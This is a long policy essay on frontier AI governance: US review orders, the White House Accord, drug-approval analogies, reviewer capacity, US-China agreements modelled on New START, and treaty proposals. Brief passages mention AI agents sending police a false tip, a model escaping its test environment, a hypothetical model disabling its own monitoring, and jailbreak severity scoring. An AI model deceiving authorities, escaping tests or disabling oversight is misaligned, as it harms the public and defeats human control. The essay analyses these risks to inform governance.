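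Some companies knew the contents well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented jointly on a draft, and the White House accepted their request to keep the government out of A/B testing (comparing two versions of a model) during development, according to Politico reporting cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reports that some smaller companies attended the August meeting but open-source developers largely missed the preview.

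On 10 September the framework was still secret. Neither the government nor the companies had to publish a review's results or even disclose that it had taken place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sam Altman did say that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive".

There is a decent argument for keeping the test questions secret, because developers could train their models to pass a published test, and hostile states could learn what American officials worry about. But this argument doesn't apply to the deadline, the right to appeal or the level of danger that leads to a restriction, all of which officials could publish without revealing the questions.

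Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until the United States had tested them. An official said the aim was to secure American systems first (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, although British testers had helped examine Fable 5 before its launch. With this change, developers lose a second opinion at the stage when they can most easily act on it.

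The American centre may also struggle to do the work alone. It has an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent leader, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. It has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress the findings, while others hope that closer ties to the president will bring the centre more money. Both could happen, since even a well-funded centre could find it hard to publish findings the White House disliked.

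### A common text without a regulator

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred term for AI. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, including for hacking
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
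- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

All six companies made the same commitments, so the Accord avoids the most obvious unfairness of the Fable 5 order. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the Accord as stating that it may later make sense to turn the four steps into law. Until then, no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

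The Accord is 308 words long, as KSL reports, and the White House didn't explain how it would monitor compliance. The voluntary commitments that companies made under President Biden at least included specific guidelines for tests, according to Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute. When Anthropic disclosed in October that its agents had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, the White House said that notification was "not optional", although none of the Accord's four layers covers notifying the government. Anthropic had promised in June to report malicious activity, but that promise binds only Anthropic.

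According to CNA, the signatories agreed on 3 December that by 31 December each company would have an internal team and an outside auditor, and would announce how it will put its internal controls in place. The agreement also sets a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for those controls, and the companies will aim for their board committees to have met by then. A federal task force is also preparing a report on the risks and opportunities of AI, due within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

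The minimum standards will arrive 124 days after the signing if the companies keep to the schedule. David Robinson, who recently left a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, told AP that the time between model generations is now "measured in weeks". Shared commitments can therefore also lag behind the technology, even when they are voluntary and only six companies have to agree.

### Which faults better procedure could fix

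Most of the complaints about the Fable 5 order concern things that a government could change without giving up individual decisions.

| Complaint | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Secret criteria and no written reasons | Missing procedure |
| No real chance to reply | Missing procedure, although an emergency leaves little time |
| A ban on foreign users cut off Americans too | No suitable statute |
| Models with similar abilities stayed on sale | Partly the case-by-case method |
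| Officials may have been punishing a company they disliked | Partly the case-by-case method |
| Each model needs a lot of expert time | The case-by-case method |

A statute could require officials to hear the developer first and give reasons, as German law normally does, with a shorter hearing in emergencies.

Treating similar models alike is harder, because an official who investigates one model has no reason to look at the others. A rule that suspended every model above a published level of danger would have protected Anthropic better. Under a case-by-case system, the law could still require officials to try a reported jailbreak on several leading models, then either restrict all those that give the same result or explain why they are treating them differently. Anthropic made such a comparison within the nineteen days. In an emergency, officials might have to suspend the first model before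 they finish testing the others.

Officials would also need a common measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on four questions: how much capability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first question. But it might score fairly high on the third, because it needed little more than an ordinary request. Unless the measure also specified how to combine the scores, two officials could agree on every score and still disagree about whether to suspend the model.

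Procedure does least to address suspicions of favouritism. Juan Londoño, an analyst at Cato, warned before the suspension that the June order could become a weapon against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A written finding would let a court check whether the evidence supported the decision, but not whether officials had looked for similar evidence against a company they liked.

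### What drug approval can teach

Drug regulators also decide case by case, and they have had decades to develop their procedures. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), examine whether the same approach would suit frontier AI. They describe approval regulation as required experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. A drug company has to run trials before it can sell a drug, so the regulator rarely has to base a decision on a phone call from a competitor.

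The FDA's procedures also separate decisions that the White House combined. Before a company first tests a new drug on people, the agency has 30 days to object, the same period as in the June order and the MIRI draft treaty. Approval for sale comes only after further trials, which usually take years. If an approved drug turns out to be an imminent hazard, the government can suspend it at once but must offer the company a prompt hearing. Anthropic had no comparable right under the June order.

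Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the approach would transfer easily. They point out that the regulated product is hard to define, that the harms are deeply uncertain and can spread beyond the user, and that several companies may share responsibility for one system. Fable 5 illustrates the first difficulty. A tablet has the same chemistry in the pharmacy as it had in the trial, but Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so a regulator would have to decide whether it was approving the model, the safeguards or the combination, and whether the new classifier required a new approval.

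*Certified Safe* (2024), which cites Carpenter and Ezell, nevertheless urges governments to make several preparations and then seriously consider approval regulation. It notes that the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024, which shows that an agency can review many AI products. But a device that detects tumours in scans has one stated purpose, and reviewers can compare its results with doctors' diagnoses. Fable 5 is harder to review because it has a very wide range of uses and some users try to make it misbehave.

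### Forty reviews a year

Suppose that developers submit 40 models a year and that each review takes six person-months. The agency would need 20 full-time reviewers to do the 240 person-months of work. Finishing a review in a month would take six people, so the agency could form three teams, with two people left over.

This would be enough only if the models arrived evenly, at about 3.3 a month. If they arrived at random, more than three would come in about 43% of months, and with no spare capacity to catch up, the backlog would tend to grow. With 30 reviewers in five teams, models would outnumber teams in only about 12% of months. Developers often release models in response to each other, which would make busy months busier.

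If a reviewer costs $300,000 a year, 30 of them cost $9 million, or 90% of the American centre's budget before it pays for any computing power. Spread over 40 reviews, that is $225,000 each, less than 0.1% of the cost of a $300 million training run. If Congress made developers pay for the reviews, as drug companies already pay the FDA, the centre could probably afford enough reviewers to finish them on time. Hiring those reviewers would be harder, because AI companies want the same people and can pay them more.

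More reviewers could also make decisions less consistent, because five teams might judge the same evidence differently. The agency would need common tests and someone to compare the results. A few times a year, it could give two teams the same model without telling them about the duplicate review. If they disagreed about whether to approve it, the agency would know its criteria were too vague and could correct them before a developer complained.

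### Thirty days in a seven-week race

A model typically leads Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, for about seven weeks. If only one developer had to wait for a review before releasing its model, the wait would use up much of that lead.

| Length of review | Share of a 49-day lead | Days of lead left |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as some in industry wanted | 29% | 35 |
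| 30 days, as in the June order | 61% | 19 |
| 90 days, as in the May draft | 184% | None |

The developer would lose less than the table suggests if it could use the time to finish its product or prepare the launch. It would also lose much less if every developer had to wait. If every release moved back by 30 days, each model would still lead for about seven weeks, and customers would get all of them a month later. A review that applies to all developers is therefore easier to accept than a voluntary one, which puts participants at a disadvantage. Foreign developers outside the system would still gain a month on those inside it.

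Reviews also take longer when governments test a model one after another. If British testers had to wait for a 30-day American review and then took 30 days themselves, the two reviews would take 60 days, longer than a typical lead. Developers would have a strong reason to skip the second one. If both governments tested at the same time, they could finish in 30 days and compare results.

Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, would stop treating release as the main checkpoint. She told Axios that companies are under so much commercial pressure to launch quickly that any test before release could easily be rushed. Regulators could instead assess each company's most capable models at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter, including models still in internal use.

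Assessing six developers every quarter would mean 24 assessments a year. At six person-months each, they would require 12 full-time reviewers, and the agency could spread the work evenly because it would set the dates. But a quarter is nearly twice as long as a typical lead. A developer could start using a new model the day after an assessment, and almost three months might pass before anyone from the government examined it. The agency would therefore also need to conduct assessments after unusually large jumps in capability, and developers would have to be required to report those jumps.

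## The case for agreements between two states

The foreign developers that matter most to American regulators are in China, and vice versa. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI supercomputers it counted, and China had about 15%. In November 2026, President Trump ranked the United States first in AI and China second, and suggested that no other country was close, as Frudd reported in *Bessent* (2026). If the two governments agreed on limits and enforced them at home, those limits would cover most frontier training runs, even if no other country had joined.

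Two governments can also reach some agreements quickly. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on a channel for reporting AI incidents in talks with Chinese officials one weekend in September 2026, and the White House announced the channel the following Friday.

Two parties can also keep secrets more easily. Wasil and colleagues note that the commission overseeing the first START treaty met confidentially and passed on only agreed outcomes. An American official might explain to one Chinese counterpart how a model broke out of its test environment, but probably not to 190 delegations. Some former American officials also expect talks to give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).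 Beijing would gain similar insight into Washington's, and officials on either side who suspect they are giving this away will say less.

Finally, each state can respond to a breach in kind. If China turned away American inspectors, the United States could turn away Chinese ones the next day, without asking a court or a council of other states. The strategic arms treaties relied on this reciprocity for decades.

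### How New START worked

New START, the last of these treaties, entered into force between the United States and Russia in February 2011. It gave both sides seven years to get down to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Each side could choose its own mix of weapons within these limits. Each bomber counted as one warhead toward the warhead limit, however many it could carry.

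Twice a year, each side gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bombers and their locations. Every missile had its own identifier, and each side updated its list by notifying the other when a missile moved or went to be scrapped. Both sides watched the sites by satellite, and each could check the other's list on the ground in up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones.

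At a missile base, the inspectors picked a missile and the hosts opened it so the inspectors could count its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads first, which let the inspectors count them without seeing their design.

A few inspections can be enough to catch cheating if the hosts don't know which missile the inspectors will pick. Suppose a state secretly puts extra warheads on 10% of its missiles. One random check has a 90% chance of missing them, but ten checks in a year have only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of all missing them, so the inspectors would catch the state that year about 65% of the time.

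New START broke down over a dispute largely unrelated to missiles. Inspections stopped during the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, and President Putin gave Western support for Ukraine as the main reason. The United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors that June. Both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits, but neither could properly check the other's compliance. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 because it allowed only one extension, which the two sides had used in 2021.

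The United States answered Russia in kind, but this didn't bring the inspections back. Two states that sign an agreement usually have many other disputes, and any of them can end it. In November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian leaders declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). That statement includes none of New START's limits or inspections.

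### Counting missiles and counting chips

An AI treaty on this model would need something to count.

| | Visible by satellite | What inspectors could count | What they still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Missiles and launchers** | Mostly: silos, submarines in port, bombers on airfields | Launchers, and the warheads on a missile they pick | How many warheads are on the other missiles |
| **Chips** | No | Chips and serial numbers in a declared building | Whether there are more elsewhere, and what any of them compute |
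| **Data centres** | Large ones, from their cooling equipment and power lines | Buildings, and the electricity each one uses | Whether the machines train models or serve customers |
| **Training runs** | No | Jobs in a cluster's records | Whether the records are complete |

Data centres are the closest equivalent to missile launchers, because they are large and stay in one place. Chips are harder to track. The hypothetical training run of 5e26 FLOP from the earlier sections uses 100,000 of them, about 143 times the number of missiles and bombers that New START allowed each side to deploy, and a few lorries could move thousands overnight. Inspectors could sample the chips as they sampled the missiles, but only in buildings they knew about.

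Training runs are hardest of all, partly because they are short. A missile can sit in its silo for decades, whereas the hypothetical run lasts 116 days. Suppose that a country has 40 data centres large enough to hide such a run, and foreign inspectors visit 18 of them a year at random. They would make about six visits during the run and have a 15% chance of entering the right building. To reach the 65% of the missile example, they would need about 26 visits in those 116 days, a rate of about 80 a year. Inspectors who entered the right building would still have to recognise the run.

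The first START treaty offers a better model for this than New START does. Wasil and colleagues write that its inspectors stayed at certain facilities around the clock and checked every vehicle and container large enough to hold a weapon the treaty covered. New START dropped this practice, possibly because of the expense. But a few resident inspectors would add very little to the cost of a $300 million training run.

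The hosts would worry more about what the inspectors might learn, because a commercial data centre holds customers' data and model weights, which a visitor might copy. Engineers would have to devise something like the covers on the warheads, perhaps a sealed device that reports how much computation a cluster has done without revealing the code. Each side would also have to trust that the other hadn't tampered with it.

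### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments are far from a treaty like this. Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start an official dialogue on AI, and the first round took place in May 2024, according to Fudan University. Later that year they also agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little cooperation followed, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

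In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold a government dialogue on AI, which China confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Much like the commitment from 2023, this one bound them only to talk. Bessent also spoke of a "protocol" to keep advanced models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026).

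The United States and China put more in writing in September, after Xi's state visit to Washington. The American text is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), whose AI clauses appear in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese text is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence".

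| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| **Status of the dialogue** | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| **Purpose** | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| **Next round** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Incidents** | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

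The texts match on nearly everything except the name. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, Trump claimed that Xi liked the term "super intelligence", while Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording".

These clauses commit the two governments to meet once more and set up an incident channel. They don't require either government to test a model, limit a training run or report any particular event. The American text also doesn't define an incident, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

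Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* proposed different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent getting unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The July attack on Hugging Face would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. Unless the two governments agree on a threshold, either could stay silent about such an attack and still believe it had kept its promise.

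The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November US Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned against illusions about their differences. His speech binds neither government. But testing practices would be a sensible first subject, since the two governments can compare them without giving up any computing power.

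Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Xi also said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. China gave no details or timeline for the plan, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). A new American rule restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day of the meeting.

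Frudd reports that Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted moderate safety regulations, but none that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". A fourth meeting was due in December at the G20 summit in Miami. As of 24 November, neither government had published results from the round of dialogue due that month.

Chris McGuire, the Council on Foreign Relations fellow who criticised the secret testing framework, told a panel that September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can support. He may be right, but New START followed decades of earlier treaties, and the first American and Soviet talks on strategic arms didn't produce on-site inspections either.

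### An understanding that nobody wrote down

The most specific result of the Shenzhen meeting concerns weapons. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that AI shouldn't be autonomous "for major military actions" and that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

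These versions differ a lot. Suppose that software on a patrol boat detects a small drone and shoots it down without human approval. That would break an agreement covering "any" military decision, but probably not one covering only "major" operations. "Involved" is also vague, since an officer who approves forty targets in ten minutes is involved in each decision but has little time to think about any of them.

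The understanding wasn't in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA, the American government's broadcaster. Xinhua reported that Xi called for human control of AI in general, and its account doesn't mention military decisions. An oral promise can be binding under international law, but someone must first establish what the parties promised, and only one of them has publicly described this promise. The understanding has no definitions, no inspections and no way to settle a dispute.

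The promise of human involvement could still do some good. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A president's promise gives his generals a reason to write such limits. The militaries could also define them in the memorandum on crisis communication that they promised in September to conclude, although the Chinese text doesn't link that memorandum to AI.

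### One agreement on two runs

Suppose the two governments wanted to go further and try real limits on one run each. The American run is the hypothetical one of 5e26 FLOP. The Chinese developer plans a run of 2e26 FLOP on 80,000 weaker chips, each performing 2e14 useful operations a second.

| | American run | Chinese run |
|---|---|---|
| **Planned computation** | 5e26 FLOP | 2e26 FLOP |
| **Operations per second** | 5e19 | 1.6e19 |
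| **Dates, leaving out halts** | 1 March to 25 June | 1 June to 24 October |
| **Reaches 2e26 FLOP** | 16 April | 24 October, when it ends |
| **Reaches 40% of its total** | 16 April | 29 July |

Each developer would accept roughly the same clauses as in an agreement on a single run. The governments would add a few clauses borrowed from New START. They would exchange the locations of the clusters and the number of chips in each, notify each other within a day of any halt or restart, and let two inspectors live near each site. A small joint commission would settle disputes by consensus.

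The two states could probably agree on what to test for. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), finds that many countries share four worries: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators can't control. It also reports that a Chinese framework has a special tier for models trained with around 1e26 FLOP, and that a draft bill in the US Congress uses a comparable threshold. Both invented training runs are above 1e26 FLOP.

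The dates are a bigger problem because the runs overlap for only 24 days. The American developer would halt on 16 April, more than six weeks before the Chinese run began, and Washington would have to trust Beijing to make the Chinese developer halt in the summer. By July the American run would be over, so if the Chinese developer failed to halt, Washington could not respond by withholding an American halt.

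Suppose that a state gains as much from each month of hidden cheating as it loses from each month without the other side's cooperation after it is caught. Cheating then benefits the state only if it stays hidden for more than half of the agreement's term. That is 30 months under a five-year treaty, but only about four months for this pair of runs, which lasts just under eight. New START lasted long enough to rely on responses in kind to deter cheating, but they give an agreement on two runs much less protection.

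The governments could make the runs start together, but leaving the American developer's chips idle from 1 March to 1 June would cost nearly $240 million. It would be cheaper to keep the finished American model out of use until the Chinese run had passed its tests, though the developer might then wait months to earn anything from it. The governments could also agree on a series of pairs of runs, so that a state that cheated on the first pair would lose the second. The more pairs the agreement covered, the more its common terms would resemble a general rule for both countries.

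The gap in capability also makes it harder to apply the same terms to both countries. If both developers halted at 2e26 FLOP, the American one would stop partway through training and the Chinese one only at the end. If both halted at 40% of their planned compute, the testers would examine the Chinese model after just 8e25 FLOP. Washington would object to the first arrangement, and Beijing might well object to the second, because its developer would have to halt at a level that the American one had passed without stopping. The United States and Russia could accept the same numerical limits because their nuclear arsenals were similar in size.

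The parties also disagree about the size of the gap. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Trump has claimed a lead of one to two years and doesn't want to share it. Epoch AI estimated around the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. If Trump is right, Washington gives up more than it gets by slowing down. If the gap is seven months, Washington has more reason to worry about the Chinese training run and more to gain from seeing it.

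A halt based on capability would treat the developers more evenly. Each could test its model after every 2e25 FLOP and stop when the model completed the same simulated attack in more than 10% of attempts. But each side would have to trust the other's results, so the inspectors would need to run some of the tests themselves.

The last difficulty is that New START limited weapons that the two governments owned, while companies own most of the chips and do the training. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. California has such a requirement, but the federal government's arrangements are voluntary. OpenAI's staff didn't connect the warning signs in time, so the US government could hardly have warned Beijing before the July attack.

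An order to halt would be harder still. In the Fable 5 case, the American government had to stretch export law to restrict a model that was already on sale. It has no obvious power to stop a domestic training run on 16 April to comply with a treaty, and would need a new statute or the developer's consent. Beijing can probably put more pressure on its companies, but Washington would then have to judge whether a company's records were honest or dictated by officials.

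### How long two states would be enough

An agreement between the United States and China works only while nobody else can train a model as dangerous as theirs. Both governments could slow down and find that a third country had caught up.

Open-weight models are the most immediate problem. Around the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models from any country trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. That estimate predates the models of 2026, and an average is a poor guide to any single danger. If it still roughly holds, people anywhere could download a model close to this spring's best by the summer.

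Many of the strongest open-weight models, however, come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. A treaty between the two states could therefore cover these models before their weights are released, for example by requiring tests of whether they can help people make biological weapons. This is a fairly strong argument for starting with two states, but it applies only until the weights are public.

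Developers elsewhere are further behind in computing power, but they benefit from the same gains in efficiency. Suppose a dangerous capability first takes 5e26 FLOP, and a company in a third country has enough computing power for 1e25, a fiftieth as much. The company could reach the capability after about 43 months if the computation needed falls by a factor of 3 a year, 26 months at a factor of 6, and 17 months at a factor of 16, the three rates used earlier. If its computing power also grew, it would get there sooner.

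Two states could probably control the first dangerous models for a year or more, but probably not the many that would follow. That may be enough for now for a government that mainly fears an uncontrollable system at the frontier, but it is less adequate for anyone who mainly fears terrorists with a capable model, since terrorists don't need the newest one.

Verification is difficult from the start because developers can use computing power in other countries. The Commerce Department's restrictions of 16 November cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times. A Chinese developer could therefore do part of its training run in Malaysia, for example. American inspectors stationed beside the declared cluster in China would not see that part, and a treaty between Washington and Beijing would not give them the right to enter a data centre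 in Malaysia.

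## The case for agreements among many states, and how the two models compare

The United States would need Malaysia's consent to inspect that data centre, which it could get through a separate agreement. But the developer could then rent chips in Brazil or the Gulf, and the United States would have to negotiate another agreement there. If a treaty were open to every state, each new host country could join it instead.

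Scher and colleagues estimate how soon other developers would catch up under narrower arrangements. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are rough guesses, but the second is close to the 17 to 43 months that a company with a fiftieth of the computing power would need to catch up through efficiency gains alone.

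The dangers also reach people whose governments are not party to an agreement between two states. A pathogen made with a model's help would spread to countries that had no say in the model's safeguards. Remedies can also affect other countries. When the American government acted against Fable 5 in June 2026, customers around the world lost access, and their governments had no formal way to object.

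A single text also saves a lot of negotiating. Linking every pair among n states takes n(n − 1)/2 bilateral agreements, so ten states would need 45 and the 193 members of the United Nations would need 18,528. These totals overstate the problem, because pairs such as Portugal and Peru have little need for an agreement on frontier AI. Each agreement could define a training run differently, so a developer with clusters in four countries might have to count the same computation in several ways. Ten states would need only ten agreements if each signed with a common agency, but they would first have to create the agency together.

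The main difficulty is getting many states to accept one text. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found that some describe a bilateral treaty as more feasible at first. Even advocates of international limits disagree widely about where to set them. The compute thresholds in the review range from 1e21 to 1e25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. A threshold of 1e21 FLOP would cover the hypothetical university that wants to train a translation model with 5e21 FLOP, but thresholds in most of the range would exempt it.

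### Framework conventions

States that can't agree on details can still sign a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and institutions first and leaves most specific duties to later agreements, called protocols. According to Villalobos and Maas in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, such a convention usually states the objectives, commits members to broad duties such as taking "measures" towards them, and creates a regular conference of member states that negotiates the protocols.

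Vague duties make it easier for rival states to join a treaty. Villalobos and Maas worry that the United States and its allies might write one treaty about model safety while China leads another about sharing AI's benefits. A framework convention could cover both subjects and keep the two groups in the same negotiations. But states can take a very long time to agree on the specific duties.

| Framework convention | Later agreement | Time between their entries into force |
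|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Kyoto Protocol | 11 years |
| Climate change | Paris Agreement | 22 years |
| Biological diversity | Cartagena Protocol | 10 years |
| Biological diversity | Nagoya Protocol | 21 years |
| Ozone layer | Montreal Protocol | 4 months |

The ozone agreements show that states can move faster, although the two texts were adopted about two and a half years apart. In that time, the computation needed for a given AI capability would fall about 16-fold if efficiency improved by a factor of 3 a year, and 88-fold at a factor of 6. Over the 11 years before Kyoto took effect, the slower rate would give a 177,000-fold fall. The trend is unlikely to last that long, but a compute threshold that diplomats discussed at the start of such a period would be useless by the end.

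Villalobos and Maas take this objection seriously, citing the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück's argument that the need for a framework convention is a sign of political stalemate, so negotiations over the protocols will probably be difficult too. Some governments may also treat the vague minimum as all they have to do.

The proposed hybrid would set specific duties from the start wherever states already agree. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste did this by regulating transport in detail and leaving liability to a later protocol. A convention on AI could also list the protocols that members must negotiate, set deadlines for them, and let an institution check compliance from the start. Members that complied could get better access to each other's markets. These measures would probably help, but governments that negotiate by the deadline may still fail to agree.

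The hybrid also depends on finding duties that states already accept. In 2024, Villalobos and Maas suggested banning certain highly advanced systems, including ones capable of longer-range planning. OpenAI has since built a model for long-running tasks, and agents that plan their own work are a large part of what the leading companies sell. States no longer seem likely to accept a ban on such systems, and may never have been. Reporting serious incidents would be a more realistic first duty, since the United States and China accepted a channel for such reports in September 2026.

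### What the Council of Europe's convention covers

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, already has a framework convention on AI, which it opened for signature in September 2024. Scholefield and colleagues describe it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The convention requires members to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI.

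The convention does much less about frontier training. Villalobos and Maas point to its exceptions for private actors, national security, national defence and activities before deployment. Each state can largely choose how to deal with risks from private companies. If a company trains a model with 5e26 FLOP and hasn't yet released it, at least the exceptions for private actors and activities before deployment are relevant. Villalobos and Maas also think most of the convention's duties repeat existing international law.

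Membership is another limit, because a state that isn't already eligible can join only if all the members agree. Even states that are invited may refuse a text they didn't help write. Brazil didn't join the Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime until 2022, and India still hadn't joined in 2024, partly because neither had taken part in the negotiations. A frontier AI treaty that depended on India's data centres would benefit from including India in the negotiations from the start.

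### A treaty that could pause a training run

Scholefield and colleagues' proposed Conditional AI Safety Treaty is far more specific. National AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and revise it over time. If a model was above the threshold, public testers with access to its inner workings would examine it at intervals during development. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management, and cloud companies would report how much computation their customers used. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to make sure development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military models as well as civilian ones, and Scholefield and colleagues think it would need both the United States and China to join to be effective.

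If the institutes ordered a test after every 1e26 FLOP, the hypothetical American run would reach a test about every 23 days. If the third test, on 9 May, showed that the model could disable its own monitoring, the American government would have to stop the run with 40% of the computation still to do. If the tests found nothing alarming, the developer could finish the run. Governments that want the benefits of frontier AI would find this easier to accept than the ban in the MIRI draft.

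But the institutes would have to trust each other. Scholefield and colleagues expect that some tests will need such deep access that an institute can run them only on models from its own country. China would therefore have to accept an American institute's judgment of an American model, and vice versa. The proposal doesn't explain what would happen if two institutes disagreed. The United States has also recently moved away from shared testing. The White House asked companies to keep new models from the British institute until the US government's testers had finished.

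A pause would also depend on tests that cannot yet certify that a model is safe, as the British institute itself has warned. Scholefield and colleagues would let institutes demand a safety case as well, which would at least make the developer explain why a good test result was reassuring.

### Who gets the chips

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that complied with the safeguards of a new international AI agency. A state that lost access could regain it by complying. Belfield modeled the agreement on the NPT's rule against exporting nuclear material to states without IAEA safeguards.

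The agreement could work with only a few active members, because the main suppliers in chip production are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in making the chips depend on one to three companies, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A register of chips could begin with reports from six companies. Each chip would have its own identifier, and the last recorded holder would be responsible if it went missing. Later chips might answer a coded signal, and a chip smuggled to another continent would take too long to reply.

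Belfield expected in 2024 that China would probably stay outside the agency at first. He argued that his agreement would still be better for China than export controls that cut off all access, because China could in principle earn back access. China might disagree, since it would have to accept inspections by an agency made up of American allies. Belfield also thought large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent the restrictions.

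The plan assumes that chips go out of date quickly, so a state can't rely on a stockpile. That assumption is reasonable for a state trying to lead, but a state can become dangerous without leading. As training gets more efficient, its old chips could eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. Belfield acknowledges that his plan would make much less sense if algorithms improved significantly. The plan would slow followers down, but it couldn't replace checks on how they use the chips they already have.

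### Open membership under two powers

Scher and colleagues combine features of both models. Any state could join their treaty, but the United States and China would run it. These two would be the first members of its Executive Council and could add others. The council's decisions would require consensus, and each member could veto what the treaty's technical body does. Other states could attend some meetings and see sensitive information if the council invited them, but could not vote. The council's members would fund the regular budget.

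The drafters want few decision-makers so that the treaty can change quickly, and they think a coalition led by the two powers could attract or pressure almost everyone else. Members would refuse to sell AI chips and chipmaking equipment to states outside the treaty. If an outsider kept working towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans, then use other means to disrupt the project. Every member would have to at least tolerate reasonable measures like these.

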